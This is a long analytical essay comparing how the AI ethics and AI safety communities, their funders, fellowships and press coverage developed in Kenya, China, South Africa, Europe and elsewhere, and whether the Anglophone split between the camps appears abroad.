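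In the United States, *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) found that responses about eight concerns were correlated (alpha of 0.87). The concerns included a robot that recommends cancer treatment, a threatened job and AI-generated scam calls. Most of them could happen to the respondent personally, so the result provides little evidence about whether such concerns correlate with fear of catastrophe.

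*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) applies a more suitable method, latent class analysis, to Pew's American data. It groups respondents with similar patterns of answers instead of grouping the questions. If the public contains an ethics camp and a safety camp, and the questionnaire covers both subjects, this method could find them. But it might find only people who worry about everything and people who worry about very little. Applying it to the same questions in Germany, Japan and Brazil would provide the missing comparison between countries.

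An interview from South Africa shows that one person can hold both kinds of worry. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI*, by Lau and Nugroho, describes 48 interviews that Gallup used to test questions for a poll in more than 140 countries. One man called ChatGPT his company's 15th employee and was proud of it. He also worried about job losses in South Africa, and he connected privacy with extinction, saying of AI, "This thing is gonna kill us", partly because it knows so much personal information.

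Even a strong correlation between the public's concern about catastrophe and its concern about present harms wouldn't show that specialists get along. The camps are made up of researchers and advocates with careers and funding at stake, and a national sample of 1,000 adults may not include any of them. In experiments in the United States and Britain, Hoes and Gilardi found that reading about catastrophe didn't consistently lower people's concern about present harms, yet specialists in both countries are divided.

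### Translation and response styles

Comparing clusters between countries would also require questions that mean the same thing everywhere. A Chinese question about AI 安全 could make one person think of data leaks and another of machines that disobey, and a Spanish question about *seguridad* has a similar problem. If people in Beijing who worried about 安全 also worried about privacy, that might be because they understood 安全 to include privacy.

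Gallup's interviewees in Colombia, India, South Africa and Britain mostly took "AI" to mean chatbots, and an abstract definition confused them. Gallup therefore defines AI by common uses and names tools that people in each country know. This makes the question easier to understand, but people in different countries then have different products in mind when they answer.

Some survey respondents express feelings about AI even though they had never heard of it. In Pew's Kenyan sample, 49% had heard nothing about AI but only 10% gave no answer about their feelings, so at least 39% expressed a feeling despite having heard nothing about it before the survey. In India, 26% gave no answer.

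Whatever the subject, some people also tend to choose the middle option, while others tend to agree with every statement or pick the highest number. South Korea's 16% suggests little concern, but 61% there chose "equally concerned and excited". That could reflect real ambivalence or a preference for the middle option, and one question can't distinguish them.

Some survey respondents tend to agree with statements regardless of content, which makes unrelated worries look related and camps harder to identify. If this tendency accounts for a fifth of the variation in each answer, two otherwise unrelated worries will correlate at 0.2. A country where more people answer this way will seem more united than it is. Researchers can reduce the effect by wording half the statements so that agreement means less worry.

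The way pollsters reach people may matter even more. Pew found Brazilians among the most concerned in its survey, and more Mexicans and Argentines were concerned than excited. Ipsos, however, places Latin Americans among the more excited. Pew interviewed people face to face in all three countries, while Ipsos usually recruits online. Ipsos' *Our Life With AI 2025 Topline* (2026), for example, describes a survey for Google of about 21,000 adults recruited online in 21 countries. Pew also found that people who are online almost constantly are more likely to be excited about AI. Ipsos asks about products and services that use AI, which may bring more pleasant examples to mind than Pew's phrase "daily life".

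Hagerty and Rubinov warn against explaining the remaining differences by culture. They give the case of a doctor in California who suspected that a Mexican immigrant's beliefs about medicine were keeping him from bringing his son for HIV treatment. The man was a low-paid bus driver who couldn't afford to miss work. Differences between Kenyan and German answers about AI could also have practical causes, since in Pew's data the share of people who have heard a lot about AI correlates strongly with national income (0.81 across countries).

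## Fellowships, chapters and NGOs that carried the two communities abroad

How researchers in a country entered the field may affect whether they take sides. A research community usually reaches a new country in stages. Someone translates its main texts or starts a reading group, and students who like the arguments sign up for a course. A few of them get a stipend to write a paper with a mentor, who may live on another continent. Some then take jobs abroad, while others stay or come home and teach the next group. The funders and teachers choose the reading list and could pass on their opinion of the rival camp along with it.

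### The ILINA Program in Nairobi

The ILINA Program trains young Africans to study catastrophic risks, especially from AI. Its founder, Cecil Abungu, studied law at Strathmore University in Nairobi and at Harvard, then began a PhD at Cambridge. According to the profile *Cecil Abungu* from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Abungu works on developing countries' role in governing catastrophic AI risk, on traditional African thought about the long-term future, and on algorithmic discrimination, which is an ethics subject.

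The early money came from the safety side. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation since renamed Coefficient Giving, recommended $294,000 for Abungu to organise a fellowship for students and recent graduates from English-speaking Africa. The fellowship was on effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. The foundation also supported Abungu's early career, according to Manifund's *AI Alignment Research Lab for Africa*.

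By its third year, the ILINA Program offered a 12-week seminar, in Nairobi or online, and a fellowship that paid $3,500 (ILINA Program, 2024). Fellows worked on a project with a mentor for about three months, at least 20 hours a week. They could choose AI governance, technical alignment, pandemics or animal welfare, a mixture typical of effective altruism. Earlier participants had gone on to programmes such as the research fellowship at GovAI, a centre for AI governance that began in Oxford.

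ILINA now wants to pay its junior fellows $12,000 each, to match other fellowships on existential risk from AI. Its appeal to donors on the small-project funding site Manifund, *ILINA Junior Research Fellowship*, cites alumni who now work at leading AI governance organisations. Many such organisations are in Britain or the United States, so the programme could place many alumni at them and still leave few researchers in Kenya.

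The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a Californian charity, receives grants on ILINA's behalf. One backer is Jaan Tallinn, who sat on the EU's expert group. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $369,000 from Tallinn for ILINA, including $79,000 that the three advisers on a "Fairness Track" recommended. Two of them were Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, who favour bridging the camps in their own research. Their role in distributing a safety donor's money is relevant when weighing their study. The fund adds that its advisers often crossed between tracks, so money from the Fairness Track doesn't prove that ILINA works on fairness.

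### Concordia AI in Beijing

Concordia AI, a social enterprise in Beijing, grew more out of translation than out of training. Its founder, Brian Tse, was an investment banker at J.P. Morgan before turning to AI. He was also a senior adviser to the Partnership on AI, an American non-profit, according to SCAI's *Brian Tse* (2025), a conference profile from Singapore. Tse wrote the Chinese version of OpenAI's charter and advised AI authors on publishing in China, according to GovAI's *Brian Tse*.

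Concordia AI soon also began to tell foreign readers about Chinese research. In 2023 it published an English report on Chinese safety research, which Tse shared with people at Britain's AI Safety Summit. Its staff then briefed more than a dozen organisations, including Google DeepMind and the Brookings Institution. The next edition, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), took its focus from the British summit and based its research categories partly on papers by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in the United States. Many foreign readers therefore received Chinese work already sorted into the safety camp's categories.

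Besides interpreting, the organisation has since written a risk management framework for frontier AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI* lists among the organisation's publications. It also runs a platform that tests frontier models. It has a second office in Singapore, and Tse advises China's World AI Conference, according to Luma's event page *AI Governance in Singapore*.

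Concordia's staff also have ties to the AI ethics community. In Carnegie Council's *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), Tse and a colleague, Kwan Yee Ng, are guests on a podcast about AI and equality. The host, the ethicist Wendell Wallach, had known Tse for years from both ethics and safety forums. Ng is an affiliate of an Oxford institute and has written for the international safety report that Bengio leads, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Kwan Yee Ng*. Speakers at a forum Concordia held in Shanghai in July 2026 included Bengio and Alondra Nelson, an American sociologist who had overseen the White House's blueprint for an AI bill of rights.

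### Cape Town and the ethics side

The ethics camp seems to spread more through universities, UN agencies and human rights organisations than through fellowships that send people to Berkeley or Oxford. Diana Nyakundi's career in Kenya is typical of this route. According to Tech Policy Press' *Diana Kemunto Nyakundi*, she is an AI fellow at Research ICT Africa and was UNESCO's lead expert for an assessment of Kenya's readiness for AI. She also founded an organisation that does research and litigation on technology policy.

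Her employer has nevertheless adopted the safety camp's term, "AI safety". Research ICT Africa's *African perspectives are missing from AI safety* (2025) said that Africa had no research institute dedicated to the subject. The University of Cape Town now hosts one, the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, as part of a development programme with British and Canadian public funding. Emily Middleton, a senior British official, says in AI4D's *Launch of the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security* that she hopes it will become a centre of gravity for African-led research.

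*About the Hub*, from the African Hub on AI Safety, Peace and Security, lists 15 honours students, four master's students and one doctoral student. The hub also runs workshops on red-teaming, quarterly hackathons, a course on AI diplomacy and exchanges with safety researchers abroad.

The hub's research, however, would mostly suit the ethics camp, so anyone who classified organisations by name would misplace it. The University of Cape Town's *Research & Innovation Focus* describes ethnographic studies of gender-based violence involving AI, harm-detection methods that researchers develop with the people affected, and tools to spot disinformation in African languages.

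The same person might also place Nancy Muriithi of Nairobi in the wrong community. Globethics, an ethics organisation in Geneva, made her an Ethical AI Governance Fellow for 2026. According to Globethics' *Nancy Muriithi*, she is a cybersecurity specialist who oversees security for 15 subsidiaries of a financial group.

### Smaller groups elsewhere

Most other safety groups in Africa are young and short of money. According to Manifund's *AI Safety East Africa (AISEA)*, volunteers at AI Safety East Africa taught 40 people from six countries in 2025, and 22 of them finished. Several promising projects stalled for lack of money. AI Safety Hub Nigeria's *Young African researchers working on AI* describes student chapters and lessons that use Nigerian scenarios. The hub also wants formal ties with foreign programmes such as MATS, which matches trainees with safety mentors in Berkeley.

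Longterm Wiki's *AI Safety Argentina* describes scholarships that pair students with established researchers at the University of Buenos Aires. In India, Open Philanthropy gave $7,000 for a university course in Hyderabad called "Responsible and Safe AI Systems", a title that would suit either AI ethics or AI safety.

European safety groups concentrate more on government. Open Philanthropy supported a seven-month fellowship that prepares people for careers in EU technology policy. Tallinn's 2025 grant recipients included SaferAI in France and the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance in Geneva. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) credits staff from organisations including KIRA, a German centre on AI risks. Its reviewers include the Ada Lovelace Institute, which more often works on the ethics camp's subjects, and the African Centre for Technology Studies.

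China's newest safety hub opened at Tsinghua University's College of AI in July 2026. The host of The Cognitive Revolution attended the launch and heard speakers name Constellation in Berkeley and LISA in London as the centres they hoped to match. The speakers counted about 16 such hubs worldwide and planned to send students abroad and host foreign researchers. The work they presented drew on American and British safety organisations such as METR and Apollo Research.

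### Chinese readers of four Western essays

Texts can reach readers abroad without a local organisation. A GovAI fellow collected 61 mainland Chinese sources on four essays that predict superintelligent AI within a few years, and reported the results in *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026).

| Essay | Subject | Chinese articles | Likely readership |
|---|---|---|---|
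| "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner | Keeping American dominance through a state-led AI project | 13 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "Superintelligence Strategy", Dan Hendrycks and others | How states could deter each other from building superintelligence | 6 | Hundreds of thousands |
| "AI 2027", Daniel Kokotajlo and others | A race between the United States and China | Over 20 | Over 1 million |
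| "The Adolescence of Technology", Dario Amodei of Anthropic | The main risks of powerful AI and defences against them | Over 20 | Over 1 million |

The best summaries appeared on WeChat accounts about AI, such as AI Era and Synced, each with millions of followers. Large technology and financial outlets covered all four essays. State-affiliated organizations showed little interest. The state outlet The Paper picked up two of the essays, and a state-backed think tank discussed a third. The liveliest arguments were on Zhihu, where threads about Amodei's essay drew nearly 280,000 views.

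About 85% of the sources took no position on the essay they described. AI Frontiers calls the overall pattern "serious, sympathetic engagement", but neutral summaries and view counts aren't evidence of sympathy. Some readers were clearly moved, including a Zhihu user who compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in a car whose front has already gone over a cliff.

Many editors softened or removed passages about China. Only 43% of the sources mentioned competition between China and the United States, though it is central to all four essays. The share was 60% for "AI 2027" and 18% for Amodei's essay. Wall Street News, a Chinese financial outlet, translated nearly all of Amodei's text but left out a paragraph describing the Communist Party as a threat. A headhunting firm replaced the Party's name with "large state entities". AI Frontiers attributes most of these changes to decisions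 by writers and editors, since the originals are freely available in China.

Chinese readers therefore got the argument about losing control of AI with much of its geopolitics removed. The study didn't follow any essay by an ethics critic such as Timnit Gebru, so it can't show whether they also heard from that camp. These readers may not be the people who do safety research. A Chinese professor who has published widely on AI safety told The Cognitive Revolution's host that colleagues don't really read "AI 2027" because it is "too political". The professor was also surprised to hear that Americans compare their estimates of the probability of doom over lunch.

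### Whether the quarrel travels with the people

In Kenya, some people work on both AI ethics and AI safety. One of them, ashioyajotham, does research for Amnesty International Kenya on how surveillance tools silence activists. As a fellow at ILINA, ashioyajotham also builds controls that detect and correct deceptive behaviour inside a model, and tests whether they still work in Swahili (*Now*, 2026). Gathoni Ireri has posts at both ILINA and the University of Cape Town's AI initiative (Tech Policy Press, *Gathoni Ireri*).

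The institutions also cooperate. Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship* seeks money for a programme in Cape Town that costs about $20,500 per fellow. The programme's organisers plan to work with ILINA, the university and the Global Centre on AI Governance, which published the African agenda for AI safety. In Brussels, safety and rights groups signed the joint letter of March 2025.

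Ben Kereopa-Yorke made the clearest attack on the safety camp at the Brookings event, where he called the movement a kind of theology. He granted that its goals were important, but wanted "safety" to mean controlling present damage, such as the water and power that data centres consume. This resembles the distraction argument from the United States and Britain, but he based it on colonisation and the rising seas around Pacific islands, so it could just as well be a local grievance.

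Grace Chege of ILINA said in her opening remarks at the same event that frontier companies alone decide which parts of a model to release and to whom, and that this leaves African safety researchers dependent on them. She wasn't answering him, but he might have shared this complaint about power. She later defined AI safety to include present risks that could grow with more advanced systems.

In China, the host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution heard second-hand that some people see AI safety as a Western scheme to slow the country down, but he met nobody who said so. Such a suspicion would set Chinese people against foreigners, and could put ethics and safety researchers on the same side.

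Much of this evidence comes from profiles and grant applications, where people mention partners and leave out disputes. It is good evidence that the two camps share some staff in Nairobi and Cape Town, but much weaker evidence that they never argue there. A shortage of jobs could also explain the cooperation. In a city with only a few paid posts in AI policy, a researcher who refused to work with the other camp might not find one.

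### Branches or local movements

These groups might be branches of foreign camps, or they might have adapted so much that they no longer resemble those camps. ILINA's research agendas contain some evidence for each view.

The ILINA Program's agenda for 2025 fits well with reading the program as a branch of the AI safety community. Its *2025 ILINA Junior Research Fellowship* invites work on preventing large biological attacks, on using existing law to avert catastrophe, and on how to make governments in the Global South "more concerned about the existential risks" of highly capable AI. A fellow who worked on the last question would start by assuming that those governments worry too little.

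The following round looks more Kenyan. ILINA Program's *ILINA 5.0. JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven areas, including African policymaking and what countries should change if they borrow from EU law. Fellows can also test whether AI systems assist surveillance and censorship, which Amnesty's researchers in Nairobi would care about. But the area on threats in the Global South mainly covers harms that wouldn't occur without frontier AI. Ugandan police cameras, which the African agenda treats as a safety problem, would probably not qualify. ILINA has changed its subjects more than its purpose, since it still wants African policy to serve "AI safety objectives".

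Concordia AI is harder to call a branch. It borrowed its early categories from the United States and Britain, but it now works with a major Chinese laboratory and has to remain acceptable to Chinese officials. The Cape Town hub has moved furthest from the safety camp, or perhaps never belonged to it. An American safety researcher would recognise its red-teaming workshops but might not understand why ethnographers were involved.

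## Whether funding, media and universities caused the split

Foreign donors paid for many of the groups that took AI safety to other countries, while universities and UN agencies did much of the same work for AI ethics. This suggests a simple explanation of the Anglophone split, which is that two sets of donors created two communities. The argument runs like this:

1. In the United States and Britain, the two camps draw on different donors.
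2. Separate donors produce separate people and venues.
3. Elsewhere, public money pays for both kinds of work.
4. The split should therefore be weak elsewhere, and should appear where the donors arrive.

### Who pays for each camp

American donors mostly favour one camp or the other. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the foundation committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, including $352 million committed in August. Its largest safety grant, $160 million, is for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher who also co-wrote the FAccT taxonomy of language-model risks.

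The other well-known safety donor is Jaan Tallinn. *Jaan Tallinn's 2024 Philanthropy Overview* reports $51 million in grants for that year, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended another $34.33 million of his money in its 2025 round. *Closing the Gap*, by bradleclerc, says that two people fund almost all AI safety work, presumably Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder behind Coefficient Giving. That claim seems out of date. *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* reports that Longview, which advises wealthy donors, directed over $50 million in 2025, though some of it went to reducing nuclear risk.

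On the ethics side, ten American foundations, including Ford, MacArthur, Mozilla and Omidyar Network, launched a coalition called Humanity AI in October 2025. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* lists five areas the coalition will fund over five years: democracy, education, culture, labour and security. The examples under "security" are driverless cars and automated lending decisions, not loss of control. Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026) names AI Now, the Center for Democracy and Technology and DAIR, the institute Timnit Gebru founded, among the groups receiving $500,000 each.

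Humanity AI's pledge averages $100 million a year, less than a third of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in 2025. But the ethics camp has other funding, and some of the pledge will go to libraries, schools and artists that few people would count as part of the camp.

A little funding crosses the divide between AI safety and AI ethics. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has had a separate Fairness Track since 2024. According to its *S-Process Tracks* (2026), the fund worries that people see fairness as a partisan value and that advisers who need consensus will therefore neglect it. In 2025 the track's advisers recommended $1.8 million, about 5% of the round and less than the $2–4 million the fund had expected. They recommended $170,000 for a responsible AI laboratory at Cornell University, but their largest recommendation, $318,000, was for GovAI, which is closer to the safety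 camp.

Private donors explain less of the split in Britain. The UK AI Security Institute's first round of alignment grants gave £27 million to 60 projects in eight countries. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the contributors. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* estimates that government funding for AI safety overtook philanthropy around 2023, through bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the EU. Coefficient Giving's growth may since have reversed that, but contrasting private money in English-speaking countries with public money everywhere else still oversimplifies.

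### Whether the money or the disagreement came first

Donors could separate two communities by choosing whom to fund, and in AI safety few people make that choice. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, says that dozens of philanthropists hope to spend tens of billions of dollars over several years, mostly through a tiny number of advisers. A new grantmaker could direct over $100 million in the first year and support hundreds of people full-time. At Coefficient Giving, a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member investigating it.

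Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott compared effective altruist giving in AI safety, tropical diseases and cultured meat. They found ambitions in the movement to direct how knowledge is produced and to redraw the boundaries between experts, though people within the movement contest these ambitions. If they are right, donors helped shape AI safety as well as fund it.

Tallinn's own account suggests instead that his money went where people were already working on AI safety. When a commenter asked why a European gave so much money in the United States, he answered that the options were better there and that his early contacts still mattered. When he became interested in AI safety, almost everyone who knew anything about it was in the San Francisco Bay Area, with a few more in Oxford.

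The disagreement also seems to predate most of the funding. Kate Crawford and Ryan Calo published their warning about misplaced fears in 2016, nine years before Humanity AI existed, and the pause letter came out before Coefficient Giving's recent expansion. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe the divide as a struggle over scarce resources, including funding and public attention, but they trace the tensions to different views of what the risks are, how much they matter and whether anyone can reduce them.

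Funding records don't settle whether money or research came first. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that the two almost never come at the same time. Interpretability, the study of how models work inside, gets about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict, whereas money for governance came before the publications. Grant records probably understate the money behind interpretability, because AI companies employ many of its researchers.

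The split can be both a cause and a result of separate funding. Suppose two doctoral students share an office, and one puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% while the other puts it at 0.1%. Without outside donors, they apply for the same jobs, go to the same conferences and may still write a paper together. If a safety donor pays for the first to spend a year in Berkeley, she gets a mentor, a web forum and a circle of colleagues whom her office mate will never meet. The grant helps turn a disagreement they already had into two separate careers.

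### What public money pays for elsewhere

In February 2026, the European Commission opened research calls worth €307.3 million under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. EU4Moldova's *Horizon Europe* (2026) reports that €221.8 million of this is for trustworthy AI, data services and European "strategic autonomy". That sum also covers robotics, quantum technology, photonics and virtual worlds, so research on either camp's subjects will get much less. A narrower call, worth about €30 million according to the grants database Granted AI, is for AI that is robust, transparent and in line with European values. Both camps could apply, but the description doesn't mention loss of control.

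Many European campaign groups rely on private donors. The European AI & Society Fund has given €13.6 million to organisations in 27 countries since 2020, according to its *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI*. The Fund's *15 new grantees to hold governments, employers and tech companies accountable* describes grants for work such as defending workers' rights and opposing the profiling of black and migrant communities. Granted AI lists Ford, MacArthur and Mozilla among the Fund's backers, and all three also belong to Humanity AI. The claim that public money pays for both camps may therefore be roughly right for European laboratories, but it is wrong for much of European civil society.

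This explanation fits China better. The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) has spent 460.8 billion yuan over 40 years on about 880,000 projects across all fields of basic research, according to CGTN (2026). In its *Guide to the 2025 Annual Projects for the Major Research Program* (2025), the NSFC invited work on explainable and generally applicable AI methods. In June 2026, it invited research on AI's effects on employment, health care, education and governance, according to NYU Shanghai (2026).

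Babou and Wong identify four channels of Chinese state money for AI research and question whether anyone can credibly compare the totals with American spending. Nobody seems to know how much of the Chinese money reaches safety or ethics. An older Sixth Tone article cites Concordia AI's view that China had yet to make a major state investment in safety research, though a grant programme for generative AI safety had just begun. The Chinese calls for proposals also show that researchers can share a funder without forming one community, since a computer scientist applying to the programme on explainable AI might never meet an economist applying to the one on employment.

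Sharing a funder could make relations worse. Ford was never likely to pay for research on loss of control, and Tallinn was unlikely to pay for AI Now, so neither American camp loses much when the other raises money. This also weakens the distraction argument as a complaint about philanthropy. Where one public budget covers both, a grant to one side is money the other can't have. The EU expects to give each project in its €30 million call between €5 million and €10 million, which is enough for only three to six projects. A fairness team and a robustness team would compete for those places unless they applied together. The effect of sharing a funder therefore depends heavily on whether officials write calls that reward joint applications.

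### Where the donors have arrived

If donors spread the split, it should appear in Nairobi, where the ILINA Program receives safety money and other organisations work with UN agencies and ethics funders. Instead, some of the same people there work on both subjects. This is only mild evidence against the funding argument, because paid posts in Nairobi are scarce and the sums are small. ILINA received about 1% of Tallinn's 2025 round, and the Singapore AI Safety Hub received slightly less.

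Brussels is a better test because organisations there raise money from both sets of donors. The Future Society was due $336,000 from Tallinn in the 2025 round, and the American parent of CDT Europe is a Humanity AI grantee. Both signed the March 2025 letter asking the Commission to treat discrimination as seriously as loss of control. Some of this money came after the letter, so the case can't show how a grant changes behaviour, but it does show that groups can appeal to different donors and still campaign together.

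A safety community can start without an obvious push from foreign philanthropy, as one did in China. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) traces the Chinese safety association, CnAISDA, to a small group of Chinese scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s, and to influential policy figures who later took part in international forums. Foreign ideas clearly mattered, but people in China seem to have taken the initiative.

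### The press

Journalists may be partly to blame for the split. A reporter covering the pause letter could get a better story from a signatory and an angry critic than from someone who thought both sides had a point. Readers would learn that there were two camps, and students entering the field might feel they had to choose one. The effect should be strongest in English-language coverage, because the best-known people on each side gave their interviews in English.

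The press probably exaggerates the quarrel, since Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found so few openly hostile papers, but that doesn't mean it caused the quarrel. Members of the EU's expert group reportedly threatened in private to leave over long-term risk, and the press found out afterwards. Safety papers have also grown closer in wording to ethics papers over the years, while we would expect the opposite if hostile coverage were driving the research apart.

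The press is not fully independent of the donors either. Tallinn's 2025 round included $783,000 for the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, and Humanity AI gave the Pulitzer Center $500,000 to train and connect journalists who report on AI. The European AI & Society Fund's *Building Narrative Power* describes a €2 million programme that will help organisations in Europe develop new public stories about data centres, jobs and young people's lives. This funding doesn't show that a donor influenced an article, but it means that if the two camps' concerns appeared in different publications, editors' choices might not be the only reason.

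### Universities

Separate university faculties may help explain why the two camps have different members, but not why the split should be stronger in English-speaking countries. Universities train computer scientists apart from lawyers and sociologists, and they reward each group for publishing in its own journals. This could easily separate people who test models from people who study their effects on society. But universities in Munich, Tokyo and Beijing have separate faculties too, and what the Chinese professor said about his colleagues, that none had really studied philosophy, could be true in almost any country.

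The division between AI ethics and AI safety also doesn't match the boundaries between university faculties. Many fairness researchers are computer scientists who work on statistical definitions, while the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote one of the safety camp's founding books. A university that had its lawyers and computer scientists work together might improve its ethics papers without involving any safety researchers.

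The United States and Britain are more unusual in how much of their safety research grew up outside universities. Transformer points out that less than a decade ago a university laboratory could have afforded the few processors needed to train a language model, but that OpenAI made the breakthrough in 2018. Safety researchers had reasons to go where the models were, and private donors could support them in non-profits. In China, by contrast, most safety research groups are in universities. The academic explanation therefore depends partly on the funding one, because researchers could hardly have built separate institutions without funding.

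### Laboratories, law and real disagreement

Another possible cause is the location of the leading AI companies. Safety researchers need access to the most capable models, and many take jobs with the companies that make them. Ethics researchers who want to hold those companies to account may therefore see the safety camp as part of the industry. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected additional safety papers from 35 laboratories and other sources, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind, Google Research and Meta.

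China has leading laboratories but no visible quarrel like this, which counts against the explanation unless censorship is hiding one. Germany may eventually provide a clearer test. SPRIND (2026), the federal agency for breakthrough innovation, has chosen ten European teams for a €125 million competition to build laboratories that can rival those of the United States and China. If one succeeds and hires a large safety team, we could see whether local ethics researchers turn against it.

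Strong laws protecting rights might prevent some of the hostility. A campaigner who can report a biased hiring system to a regulator has less need to fight safety researchers for attention. Laws also affect where donors give, so the effects of law and funding are hard to separate. The European AI & Society Fund's partners say they chose Europe because it offers the greatest opportunity to back policies that protect rights. But laws can also create competition, as happened when drafters of the EU's Code of Practice had to decide which risks every company must assess.

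Limits on civil society can keep a dispute out of public view, or stop one side from organising, without changing what anyone thinks.

Real disagreement is the hardest cause to dismiss. The members of the EU's expert group shared a budget and still quarrelled, so evidently people can quarrel without separate funding. But disagreement doesn't always produce separate camps. AI Safety in China describes CAICT's ranking of AI risks, in which people who take loss of control more seriously can presumably argue for placing it higher in the next edition. The quarrel seems to start with disagreement, and the surrounding institutions help determine whether people form separate communities over it.

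### What each cause predicts

The table shows what we would expect to find if each cause were the main one.

| Main cause | Europe | China | Japan | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate donors | A split among campaign groups, less among publicly funded researchers | Weak split | Weak split | A split that grows as donors arrive |
| English-language press | Some hostility, mostly in Brussels | Little hostility | Little hostility | Open hostility |
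| Separate university faculties | Separate people | Separate people | Separate people | Separate people |
| Leading laboratories nearby | Weak split | Strong split | Weak split | Weak split |
| Weak rights law | Weak split | Strong split | Moderate split | Moderate split |
| Freedom to organise and criticise | Open quarrel | No open quarrel | Open quarrel | Open quarrel |
| Real disagreement | A quarrel wherever both kinds of expert meet | The same, perhaps in private | A quarrel once the safety camp is large enough | A quarrel once both camps are large enough |

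Kenya is the most useful case for testing whether donors and the press caused the split, because both explanations imply conflict there and little has appeared so far. China could have been a test of the effect of nearby laboratories, but limits on criticism would hide any conflict. Japan is the least useful case because its safety camp is so small that a quiet debate would be consistent with nearly every explanation.

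### Comparisons that could separate the causes

Comparing Nairobi and Singapore would be informative. Each has English-language newspapers and a safety organisation that receives money from Jaan Tallinn, but Kenyan campaigners have more freedom to attack companies and the government. If hostility developed in Nairobi but not in Singapore, Singapore's limits on civil society would be a likely reason for the difference. If it developed in neither, donors and the press would both seem less important.

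Researchers could also follow individuals instead of countries. Many papers name their funders, so researchers could check whether authors stop writing with people from the other camp after their first grant from a safety or ethics donor. A stricter test would compare applicants who narrowly won a grant with those who narrowly missed one, since the two groups should have had similar views beforehand. The Survival and Flourishing Fund would suit this test, but it would have to share data on rejected applicants, and its 2025 list has only about 90 entries.

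Researchers could test the role of disagreement by asking ethics and safety specialists in each country how likely they think humans are to lose control of AI. If German specialists disagreed as much as American ones but worked together more often, disagreement alone couldn't explain the American split.

Comparing whole countries will remain difficult. Seven causes that are each present or absent can combine in 128 ways, far more than the number of countries with both an ethics camp and a safety camp. The United States and Britain barely count as two cases, since they share a language, several donors and some AI companies. The causes also influence one another. For example, rights law attracts donors to Brussels, and donors pay for journalism.

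Coefficient Giving may unintentionally test whether funding can bring the two communities together as well as separate them. Arizona State University's *Funding Opportunity* (2026) describes the foundation's call for research on how advanced AI will affect health and wellbeing, particularly for people in poorer countries. The foundation expects to spend $10–30 million, many times what Tallinn's 2025 round gave ILINA, on subjects that overlap with the ethics camp's. If the recipients begin to publish with safety researchers, that would be evidence that it can. Applications closed on 21 August 2026, so any joint papers are probably at least a year away.
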